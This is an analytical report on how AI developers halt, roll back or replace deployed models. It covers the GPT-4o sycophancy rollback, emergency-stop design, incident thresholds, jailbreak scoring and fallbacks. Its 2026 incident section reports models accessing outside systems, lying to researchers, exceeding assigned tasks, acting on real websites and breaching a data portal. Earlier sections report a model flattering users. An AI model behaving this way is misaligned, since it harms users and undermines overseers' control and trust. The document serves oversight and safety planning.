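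Even customers without a snapshot may have rewritten their prompts for the new version or started to rely on a feature the old one lacks. After a rollback, the old model might format a date differently, and a customer's software might then reject the answer. This failure would not appear in the provider's uptime figures. A rollback a few days after a release affects few customers in this way, but one after six months could affect most of them.

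Distributors that run the model themselves, as AWS does on Bedrock, must roll it back on their own machines. A distributor will probably want to test the old version before switching, so for a time the same model name may produce different behaviour on different clouds. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep a record of everyone who hosts or has full access to a model, and make sure these partners adopt the same emergency procedures. A developer that has to compile this list during an incident will lose time.

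A rollback also depends on the old version being safe. If both versions were trained on similar data by similar methods, both may have the fault. In the scenario where the model seizes computing power, the company keeps its earlier models offline until it has tested them for the same tendency. A rollback also brings back any weaknesses that the update fixed.

### Releasing a model in stages

A new model is easiest to roll back before it has fully replaced the old one. Many software companies release an update to about 1% of traffic, then to 5%, 25% and finally everyone, with a pause at each stage. Engineers call this a canary release. At the 1% stage, the old version is still running on nearly all the servers, so engineers can roll back by changing the rule that divides the traffic, which takes minutes and barely affects capacity.

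Staged release also limits how many people a fault can reach, though a small share of a large service's users is still a lot of people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives a figure of 500 million weekly ChatGPT users for spring 2025, 1% of which is five million.

The stages have to last long enough for faults to appear. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance that it occurs at least once. If the service handles ten million conversations a day, a 1% stage would take three days to reach that number, and a 10% stage about seven hours. Rarer faults take longer, and some harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, may take weeks to develop in any one user. A company in a hurry to launch will be tempted to shorten the stages.

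Somebody also has to recognize the fault. Crashes and slow answers set off alarms, but a change in a model's character may show up in the data as an improvement.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI made this mistake with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind much of ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

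The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user. It also changed the model's reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to produce the kind that score well. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those scores. People often prefer to hear that they are right, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

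OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the launch, and they seemed to like it. The company compared versions by ratings, preferences and patterns of use, none of which distinguishes a helpful answer from a flattering one. Its other tests also looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to go by the favourable numbers and launched the update.

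The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI then spent two days watching how people used the model and what they reported. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes contained little detail. This may have delayed discovery of the problem, since users who noticed something strange did not know that the model had changed.

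By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. A prompt is only text, so OpenAI could change it without loading new weights on any server. The model still had the flattering tendencies it had learned in training, and the new instructions could only counteract them.

OpenAI began a full rollback of the update on Monday 28 April. The company said this took about 24 hours "to manage stability and avoid introducing new issues across the deployment". It has not described the individual steps, but its explanation is consistent with gradually replacing the model while the service kept running. ChatGPT did not have to go offline, so the rollback did not reduce uptime, but it also removed the update's other improvements.

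About five days passed from when the first users received the update to the end of the rollback. OpenAI took roughly three days to notice the problem and make its first correction, and the rollback took most of the remaining time. If the company could have reverted instantly on Monday, people would still have used the faulty version for about four days. If it had recognized the fault on Friday and taken the same 24 hours to revert, the episode would have lasted about two days. The delay in noticing was therefore the larger problem, and it arguably began before the launch, with the testers' warnings.

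This rollback was easier than many others would be. The update was to ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs itself, so the company did not have to wait for distributors to switch, and users had had little time to adapt to the new version. A developer that found the same fault after several months, in a model running on three clouds and inside thousands of products, would face a longer rollback and many more complaints.

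OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to offer some updates first to volunteers for direct feedback. Volunteers could describe changes in the model's character that a thumbs-up rating doesn't show. But they would not be typical users, and the people most at risk from a flattering chatbot might be the least likely to complain.

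### Stopping an agent partway through a task

An interrupted chatbot leaves an unfinished answer, but an agent can leave much more behind because it sends emails, edits files and runs programs. The model only chooses each step. A separate program called a harness carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next one. If the developer halts the model, the harness receives no further instructions, but whatever the agent has already started continues.

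Suppose a company asks an agent to move 10,000 customer records to a new database, and the agent deletes each original once it has copied it. If the model goes offline after 6,000 records, neither database is complete, and staff who open the old one will find most of their customers missing. It would be safer for the agent to copy all the records, check them, switch to the new database in one step and delete the old one later. The agent could then stop at almost any point without damage. This approach does not work for actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as paying a supplier or sending an email.

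The agent may also have started jobs that no longer need the model, such as a script that runs every night. It may hold passwords or access keys, which remain valid until they expire or someone revokes them. A script the agent wrote on Monday can therefore keep using its key on Tuesday, even if the model has been switched off. Keys that expire after a few minutes reduce this risk.

The harness can undermine a halt. Programmers usually design harnesses to survive outages, so when the model stops responding, the harness retries the request or sends it to a different model. The second model then continues from a record of the first one's work, including any bad plan. If the original model returns two days later, the harness may resume the old task even though circumstances have changed.

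To stop an agent properly, someone has to pause the harness, revoke the agent's keys, find and end the jobs it started, and then repair or finish the incomplete work. If the agent may be acting maliciously, the keys should probably be revoked first, even though this could interrupt a job at a bad moment. When an agent runs on a customer's systems, the developer can do almost none of this, because it controls the model but the customer usually controls the harness and the keys. Only the developer can halt the model for every customer at once, but a customer can stop its own agent more cleanly.

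Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that the organisations that use the models should have this control. He compares an advanced model to a powerful employee, who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's influence without being malicious. Companies already limit what such employees can reach and record what they do, and he argues that they should do the same with models and assume from the start that a model is compromised. He also wants an emergency brake that lets someone in authority stop a model at any moment, even halfway through a job.

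Nadella wants the controls to be outside the model, so that the model cannot bypass them. He bases this on a computer security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. In practice this means separating the model from the harness, and both from the list of actions the agent may take. He also wants every meaningful action to be recorded in a log that nobody can alter. After an emergency stop, staff could use the log to see which of the 10,000 records had moved and which jobs were still running.

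His argument is persuasive about where to put the control that stops an agent, but less helpful about when to use it, because he does not discuss how to leave a half-finished task in a safe state. Being able to stop an agent at any moment is of limited use to a hospital if staff are afraid to do so while the agent is updating prescriptions. Microsoft sells security software to the companies he is addressing, which is a reason for some caution, though the principle is sound whoever supplies the controls.

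In September 2026, Microsoft also proposed rules for its models' own conduct when it published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its MAI family. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) examines the draft closely from the point of view of companies that would deploy those models. Under the draft, a model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and must not hide its actions from auditors. Autonomous work has an agreed stopping condition, and the model may not continue past it or restart without fresh authorization. An agent that followed this rule would not resume an old task simply because the service had come back.

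Two other rules would make an interruption less damaging. A model should have only the access it needs, which limits what an abandoned agent can affect. It should also make operations with lasting effects visible before running them, so that in the customer records example, someone could question the deletions before they started.

These rules depend on the model's obedience, and a company may need to stop a model because it no longer obeys. The rules can therefore supplement outside controls but not replace them. Hennis notes that Microsoft was not yet using the draft code to train its models, and that the code does not apply to other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. An OpenAI model on Azure would not be covered, even if a customer bought it from Microsoft.

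The draft also requires a model to fail at a task if success would mean a serious breach of the code. Hennis advises companies to warn their service desks about this, because a model that refuses to finish a job may be working as designed. Staff who receive a complaint will see an incomplete job and no reported fault, and they may well restart the agent unless its records show why it stopped.

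## Deciding to halt: incident response and its thresholds

A developer that can switch off a model still has to decide when to do it, often quickly and with little evidence. Computer security teams face the same problem when they suspect a break-in, and they handle it with a routine called incident response. O'Brien and colleagues adapt this routine to AI models, drawing on a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their version has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery.

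### The four stages

During preparation, the developer works out how its model could cause serious harm, decides what evidence would justify acting, and writes down who may do what. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' examples, the threshold is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Staff then call an emergency meeting, keep the model running only for customers whose safety depends on it, and move everyone else to the previous generation. This planning saves time later. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said preparation reduced the red tape when the company had to repair its Bing chatbot.

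Monitoring combines automatic checks on requests and answers, repeated tests of the deployed model, and reports from users, researchers and journalists. Analysts sort the alerts into real incidents, harmless activity such as an authorised security test, and false alarms. A serious alert goes from the analyst to the head of the security operations centre, a team that usually works around the clock, and then to the chief information security officer.

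Execution begins once the team has confirmed a serious incident. Staff judge how bad it is, alert government contacts and partner companies, and apply a corrective measure. Recovery covers the repair, the decision to bring the model back, and a review of why earlier checks missed the problem. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for returning a model to service after it has proved capable of catastrophic failure, and would ideally have outsiders test it first.

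They leave the exact division of authority to each company. The table gives one plausible version.

| Stage | Who decides | What executives can authorise in advance | What can run automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Executives, advised by security, legal and business staff | Thresholds and emergency powers | Very little |
| Monitoring | Analysts on duty | When to wake senior staff | Alerts, and blocks on single answers |
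| Execution | Head of security operations or the chief information security officer | Restrictions, and a shutdown if no executive is available | Filters, usage limits, a temporary shutdown |
| Recovery | Executives, ideally after outside testing | The tests a model must pass before it returns | Checks for a recurrence |

### Acting at night, and acting automatically

The emergency powers matter most outside office hours. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario of a model that takes over other users' requests, the trouble starts at 1 am and analysts work out what is happening by 5 am, while the chief executive and the chief information security officer are asleep. The response plan lets the head of the duty team order a complete shutdown alone, and he or she does so because the cause is unknown and the problem is large. A real company might phone the executives, but they might not answer or might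 want an hour to think.

An automatic trigger can act without waking anyone, but it depends on a measurement that may lag behind the fault. The company in the scenario has set its system to cut off most users when people mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. In the first hour, about 15% of answers have nothing to do with the question. But people see only a tenth of those answers, because the rest go straight to other software, so complaints cannot exceed about 1.5% of the total. Complaints can reach 3% only when the share of bad answers has doubled, roughly an hour later, and only if everyone who sees a bad answer complains.

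Lowering the limit would catch the fault sooner but produce more false alarms. If a trigger halts a healthy model twice in a month and staff need half an hour each time to restore it, the service has missed a 99.9% uptime target. Staff who see frequent false alarms also learn to ignore real ones. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend a graded response, in which staff can switch on a filter on slight evidence but need strong evidence for a shutdown. Automatic action suits harm that happens within seconds and cannot be undone, such as an answer that explains how to make a pathogen.

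A company can also give many people the power to call a halt. On Toyota's production line, any worker could pull a cord to pause production, and Amazon lets customer support staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. During the COVID-19 vaccine trials, either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial, but regulators reviewed the decision to resume. AstraZeneca needed the consent of regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. Making it easier to stop than to restart is sensible when lives are at stake, but at a commercial AI service, an engineer who expects a ten-minute pause to turn into a three-week review may be slower to ask for the pause.

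### What safety frameworks say about models in use

The leading developers publish safety frameworks describing how they intend to manage the most severe risks from their models. Most of the firm language in these frameworks concerns whether to release a new model.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. It makes a firmer promise to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if it either has a clear lead with a highly capable model (roughly, one that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress) or has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures.

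The original policy was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company now argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers could set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses it of "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he credits it for admitting this openly. The current policy rarely requires a halt, but Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

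Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report on all its public models, in which it must explain whether their benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Reviews on this schedule could detect a danger that builds slowly, but would be of little use against a sudden fault. The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, which would be a good time to catch a retirement clause with no exception for emergencies.

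Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model whose remaining risk is too high "is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented". An internal group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether a model is safe enough to release, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

For models already in use, OpenAI relies on a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Staff assess how severe an incident is and notify the relevant teams, who "take action to mitigate and contain incidents" if necessary. The framework's account of the plan does not mention withdrawing a model or name anyone who may order it, although the plan itself may do both. The framework also requires OpenAI to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks might no longer hold. This record could serve as a list of reasons to halt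 the model, provided someone keeps checking it after launch.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was similarly permissive. The response it described for a dangerous capability might include pausing deployment until adequate safeguards were ready.

These frameworks also leave out most misbehaviour. Anthropic reserves its policy for dangers on the scale of existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The flattering GPT-4o update would probably have fallen below both thresholds. Developers cannot write a fixed trigger for every fault, because they cannot list faults they have not yet seen. But without a trigger, the people deciding whether to halt a model know how much revenue the company would lose each hour, and that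 may sway them.

### A simple halting rule

A basic cost comparison helps to structure that decision. Halt the model when

p × h × T > c × D

where p is the probability that the problem is real, h is the harm it causes per hour, T is the number of hours it would otherwise last, c is the cost per hour of being offline, and D is the number of hours offline. The left side is the harm that a halt is expected to prevent, and the right side is what the halt costs.

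Suppose a fault would cause $5 million of harm an hour for 48 hours, or $240 million in total, and a 24-hour halt would cost $1 million an hour, or $24 million in total. The developer should therefore halt if it believes the chance that the problem is real is more than 10%. If the hourly cost of being offline triples, as it may when more customers depend on the model, the threshold rises to 30%.

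Service credits are part of c. If they make up $100,000 of the $1 million hourly cost, abolishing them would lower the threshold from 10% to 9%. On these numbers, the credits matter much less than customers' dependence on the model.

The threshold also depends on whose costs the developer counts. Suppose it bears a fifth of the cost of a halt, mostly in lost sales, but only 5% of the harm from the fault, because its contracts leave the rest to customers and the public. If it counted only its own losses, it would compare $4.8 million with p × $12 million and wait until it was 40% sure, although the threshold for society as a whole would still be 10%.

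The rule treats harm as building up at a steady hourly rate, which is wrong for irreversible harm. If a real fault also carried a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster, the expected harm would rise by $100 million and the threshold would fall to about 7%. Some losses, such as a large number of deaths, are difficult to put into dollars.

A second omission is that the developer can learn more while it waits. The next table uses the same figures and assumes that two hours of investigation would show whether the fault is real.

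| Decision | Expected cost if p is 8% | Expected cost if p is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Never halt | $19.2m | $72m |
| Halt at once for 24 hours | $24m | $24m |
| Investigate for two hours with the model on, then halt for 24 hours if the fault is real | $2.7m | $10.2m |
| Pause for two hours to investigate, and extend the halt to 24 hours if the fault is real | $3.8m | $8.6m |

A short investigation does far less harm than either extreme, so the main decision is whether to leave the model running during it. Pausing is the better choice once the probability that the model is misbehaving exceeds about 17%. A false alarm therefore does much less harm when the developer can halt a model briefly and restore it without trouble. This advantage shrinks if the investigation takes days, as it might with a subtle change in a model's character.

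The rule also leaves out milder measures. A filter that prevents 90% of the harm might cost $100,000 an hour in wrongly blocked requests, or $4.8 million over the 48 hours. It would be worth switching on if the chance that the problem is real is above about 2%. With the filter running, a full halt is worthwhile only if that chance is above 80%, because just 10% of the harm remains to be prevented. This supports a graded response, but it depends heavily on the filter working as well as the developer thinks it does.

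Nobody will know these quantities accurately during an incident. But a company could estimate c and D in advance for each of its models, since both depend on its own customers and engineers. It would then only have to debate the harm and the probability when an incident occurs.

### Scoring jailbreaks and other misbehaviour

Estimates of harm would be easier to compare if companies used a common scale. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes one for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The right-hand column lists a suggested counterpart for misbehaviour that no user has provoked, which Anthropic's proposal does not cover.

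| Anthropic's criterion | A jailbreak scores higher if | Possible counterpart for unprovoked misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It lets the user do much more than existing tools allow | How much damage the model could do with the access it has |
| Breadth of capability gain | The same technique works for many kinds of attack | How many kinds of task bring out the behaviour |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs little skill and few attempts | How often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use |
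| Discoverability | Attackers can easily find the technique | How hard the behaviour is to notice |

Two of the criteria mean something different for unprovoked misbehaviour than for jailbreaks. Anthropic gives a jailbreak a low score for capability gain if weaker models can already do the same thing, which is reasonable because blocking it would not deprive an attacker of much. But if a model deletes a customer's files, the harm to the customer is the same whether or not other models might have deleted them too. Discoverability, which makes a jailbreak more dangerous, has to be reversed, because misbehaviour does more harm when it is hard to find and so goes on for longer.

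The GPT-4o update would have scored close to zero as a jailbreak, because flattery is of no use to an attacker. On the adapted scale it would score low for the damage in a typical conversation but high for breadth, frequency and difficulty of detection. A scale for unprovoked misbehaviour should probably also record whether the damage can be reversed and whether the model concealed what it had done. Such a scale would be harder to apply than Anthropic's, because testers can repeat a jailbreak and count how often it works but might need hundreds of thousands of conversations to reproduce a rare fault.

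Anthropic plans to match its response to the score. For the most severe jailbreaks, it will "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity", and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. That threshold is very high, and even when it is met, the company promises only preliminary mitigations, which need not include a halt. Confirming the severity could also take time.

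The proposal came after the US government acted on a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor, so the company had an interest in a scale that would rank that jailbreak low. Still, the company is right that developers and governments have no agreed standard for when to act. Outside experts would need to do at least some of the scoring, because a low score allows the developer to keep selling the model.

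### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model accessed outside systems during an internal test of its cybersecurity skills, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, and let them resume one by one after security checks.

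OpenAI went further in August, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. By then it also had early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of its cybersecurity scale. Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause, according to Constantin's *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026).

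On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, but it released the model that month with stronger safeguards. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October. In internal tests the model had reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

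In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, as it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

Some of the year's incidents took months to come to light. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A fast switch helps little in such cases because, as with the GPT-4o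 update, most of the avoidable time passes before anyone decides to act.

OpenAI has since tried to speed up both detection and the decision to halt. Its research monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

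OpenAI now halts training work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The system that carries out the halt, announced on 9 November, stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how it works. A monitor sends the system the identity of the job to stop. When that job next requests output from the model, the servers check its permission and reject the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the servers keep a temporary copy of the permissions.

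### Why these pauses are weak evidence about live services

All these measures affected research, internal tests or a model without users, so none took a working service away from customers. Anthropic did withdraw Fable 5 from customers in June, but on a government order. OpenAI kept ChatGPT running throughout the GPT-4o rollback.

The pauses still hurt the developers. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and shelving a model weeks before its launch presumably wasted a lot of work. But no customer had a contract for a training run, and no hospital or call centre stopped working when one paused. In the halting rule, c was mostly the developer's own time and computing power. The episodes are good evidence that developers will stop when the losses are their own, but little evidence of what the same companies would do with a model that thousands of businesses use.

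We can't fairly conclude that they would refuse. The misbehaviour in the Hugging Face incident occurred in a research environment, so stopping research was the natural response, and halting ChatGPT would have achieved nothing. Holding back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra also avoided a harder decision later. A developer with doubts about a model has a strong reason to act on them before launch, when nobody yet depends on it.

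OpenAI now monitors most external uses of its models as well as internal ones, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). But copying the research controls to a live service would conflict with uptime. Control Room fails closed, meaning that if it breaks down or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all the requests it governs until it is working again. In research, this loses some computing time, but on a customer service every fault in the safety switch would cause an outage. If the switch and the model each worked 99.9% of the time and failed independently, the combined uptime would be 99.8%, and monthly downtime would rise from the permitted 43 minutes to 86.

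A switch that fails open would keep the service running, but anyone who disabled the switch would also disable the halt. As a compromise, the servers could rely on their last valid permissions for a few minutes before refusing requests, which would cover brief faults without leaving the service uncontrolled for long. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says its customer services are more centralized and already have procedures for emergencies and for taking models offline. It has not publicly used these procedures on the scale of a full safety halt.

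### Practising a halt

Companies can find out whether a halt would work before an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training operators on the incidents that are most likely or would do the most harm. The training should also cover behaviour that nobody has classified yet. For such behaviour, staff need general severity levels, temporary measures to apply while they investigate, and a clear point at which to call someone senior.

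The simplest exercise is a discussion in which staff receive a fictional alert and explain what they would do. This quickly exposes gaps in authority, especially if the scenario starts at 3 am and the person who has to approve a shutdown is on a plane. To test whether the shutdown software works, engineers have to switch off a real model. Doing so for ten minutes every month would use nearly a quarter of the downtime that a 99.9% uptime target allows.

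A smaller live drill causes much less downtime. If engineers halt the model for 1% of its traffic for ten minutes, the lost requests are equivalent to about six seconds of full downtime. They can see whether the servers refuse requests properly, whether alarms go off, and whether customers' software handles the errors. They will not learn whether the other models could absorb all the traffic at once. Retiring an old model allows a fuller rehearsal because the developer already plans to switch it off for everyone, but most customers have moved by then.

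Distributors should take part in drills too. A drill could begin with an unannounced request to remove a little-used model from every cloud and end when the last cloud stops serving it. The developer should time the decision separately from the shutdown, because faster software will not help much if engineers need four minutes to shut the model down but executives need nine hours to decide.

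## Keeping a reduced service running during a halt

A halt is less disruptive if something else can do part of the model's work. Engineers call this graceful degradation, which means designing a service so that it still works, though less well, when it loses a part. The substitute can be an older model from the same developer, a model from another provider, the same model without its tools, or a person. A developer can also keep the model on for the few customers who cannot safely lose it, but all of these options require preparation.

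### An older model from the same developer

The easiest substitute is usually the developer's previous model. The customer keeps its contract, login and request format, and may only have to change the model name in its software. Notion made such a switch in June, when it moved its customers' agents from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8.

As with a rollback, the developer needs the older model loaded on enough servers to handle the newer one's traffic. Scheduled retirements make this harder. According to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026. The company has promised to preserve the weights of retired models, so it could bring one back, but not immediately.

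Customers need to test their applications on the older model too, in case it lacks a feature they have come to rely on.

### The fallback built into Claude Fable 5

Anthropic built a fallback of this kind into Fable 5 that works one request at a time. The model launched with safety classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice. Opus 4.8 gives an attacker less help on these subjects but is good enough for most legitimate questions.

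The switch is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but API customers have to set it up. If they don't, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API answers a flagged request with code 200, the web's code for success, and a field that gives "refusal" as the stop reason. A second field usually names the category, such as "cyber" or "bio". Monitoring that looks only for errors misses these refusals, so Anthropic advises customers to count them separately. Customers can resend a refused request in three ways.

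| Option | What resends the request | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side fallback | Anthropic's servers, within the same call | The Claude API and the Google Cloud version that Anthropic manages |
| Anthropic's software kit | Ready-made code on the customer's machines | Any platform |
| Manual retry | The customer's own code | The Claude API and the large clouds |

With server-side fallback, the customer can accept the model Anthropic recommends or choose up to three from a permitted list. The response includes the name of the model that answered. Later requests in the same conversation normally go straight to the substitute model for about an hour, because the same history would probably trigger the classifier again.

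Anthropic does not charge for a cybersecurity request that a classifier stops before any output. It does charge for requests flagged under biology or AI development, where it finds few false alarms, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. If a classifier interrupts an answer, the customer pays for the text produced so far. If a substitute model then answers, the customer also pays for that answer at the substitute's rates. Each model has its own cache of the conversation, so switching models means filling a new cache, which costs more than reading the old one. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund for this extra caching cost, which a customer's own retry code must claim within five minutes.

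Fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback, according to Anthropic's launch figures. That figure includes both dangerous and harmless requests, and in biology the harmless share was evidently large. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and an update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Before then, people who asked about lab results or symptoms often got the weaker model. The classifier that Anthropic added before restoring Fable 5 increased the number of harmless requests flagged during routine coding and debugging.

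This fallback would not have kept customers' software running during the June withdrawal, because only a classifier's refusal triggers it. A customer whose request fails for another reason, such as an overloaded server, gets an error. Anthropic could extend the mechanism to cover a halt, but the substitute would then have to handle all of Fable 5's sessions instead of fewer than one in 20. Even now, if the substitute is overloaded, the customer gets only the refusal.

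### The dispute over hidden degradation

One of Fable 5's safeguards originally deliberately weakened the model's answers to requests about developing frontier AI models, without notifying the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, which describes its tests and safeguards. According to the passage reproduced in Willison (2026), the methods included rewriting the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

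In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported an angry response from researchers, including some who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did.

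Willison quoted Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, and that it could release one quickly with very few false positives. This argument has some merit, since attackers can use each notice to work out where the boundary lies. But a customer who gets a weakened answer without a notice has no reason to try another model, and may spend days looking for a bug in its own code.

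A developer has even less reason for secrecy during a halt, because it is replacing the model for everyone and has no particular attacker to mislead. If it switched to an older model without telling customers, they would discover the change through failures in their own systems.

Anthropic has kept the visible design for later models. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. If they turn off automatic switching, a flagged conversation pauses instead. The notice is useful because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed may trigger a fallback.

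### When the older model has the same fault

Fable 5's fallback works because the danger comes from a capability that the older model has less of. But misbehaviour often comes from a tendency, which a less capable model may share. In Anthropic's tests before launch, the model underlying Fable 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, about the same as Opus 4.8. If Anthropic had later found that level unacceptable in Fable 5, moving everyone to Opus 4.8 would probably not have helped much.

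The jailbreak behind the June order led Fable 5 to write code that demonstrated how to exploit a software vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from two other developers, and all of them produced the demonstration. Moving users to any of those models would not have removed the ability that caused the alarm. The result also supports Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor.

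The objection is much weaker when a recent update introduced the fault. OpenAI could return to the previous GPT-4o because the new training had made the model more sycophantic. Before switching, a developer can often check whether the substitute has the same fault by running the prompts that exposed it, though a short test may miss a rare fault.

A substitute model that works well on its own can also repeat bad behavior from the work history it inherits. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks that ran over several sessions, and changed the model partway through. The new model tended to work the way the old one had. For example, a large Qwen model normally checked its shopping more often than a small one, but after inheriting the small model's history, it checked barely more often than the small model.

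Passing on a summary instead of the full history reduced this effect, but when the small model took over from the large one, it also cut the share of remaining tasks completed from 28.6% to 14.7%. Halting the newest model will often mean a similar switch from a stronger model to a weaker one. The developer or customer then has to choose between a substitute that works better and one that is less likely to copy its predecessor. The experiments tested only harmless habits, so they do not establish that deception or flattery would spread the same way. Still, if an agent has misbehaved seriously, it seems wise to accept a lower completion rate and start the substitute from a summary.

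### A model from another provider

A second provider protects a customer against a fault that affects only one developer's models, and in theory it greatly improves uptime. To use one, the customer needs another contract, approval from its own security and privacy staff, tested prompts, and software that can send requests to either provider.

Suppose two providers are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently. Both are down 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% of the time, so the customer has at least one of them 99.9975% of the time. If a shared cause also takes both down 0.1% of the time, that figure falls to about 99.9%.

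| Arrangement | Uptime | Downtime in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 99.5% | 3.6 hours |
| Two independent providers | 99.9975% | 65 seconds |
| The same two, if switching works 95% of the time | 99.97% | 12 minutes |
| The same two, with a shared cause of failure | 99.9% | 44 minutes |

The shared cause accounts for 43 of the 44 minutes in the last row, so adding a third independent provider would cut downtime by only about a minute. Spending the money on removing shared causes would cut it far more.

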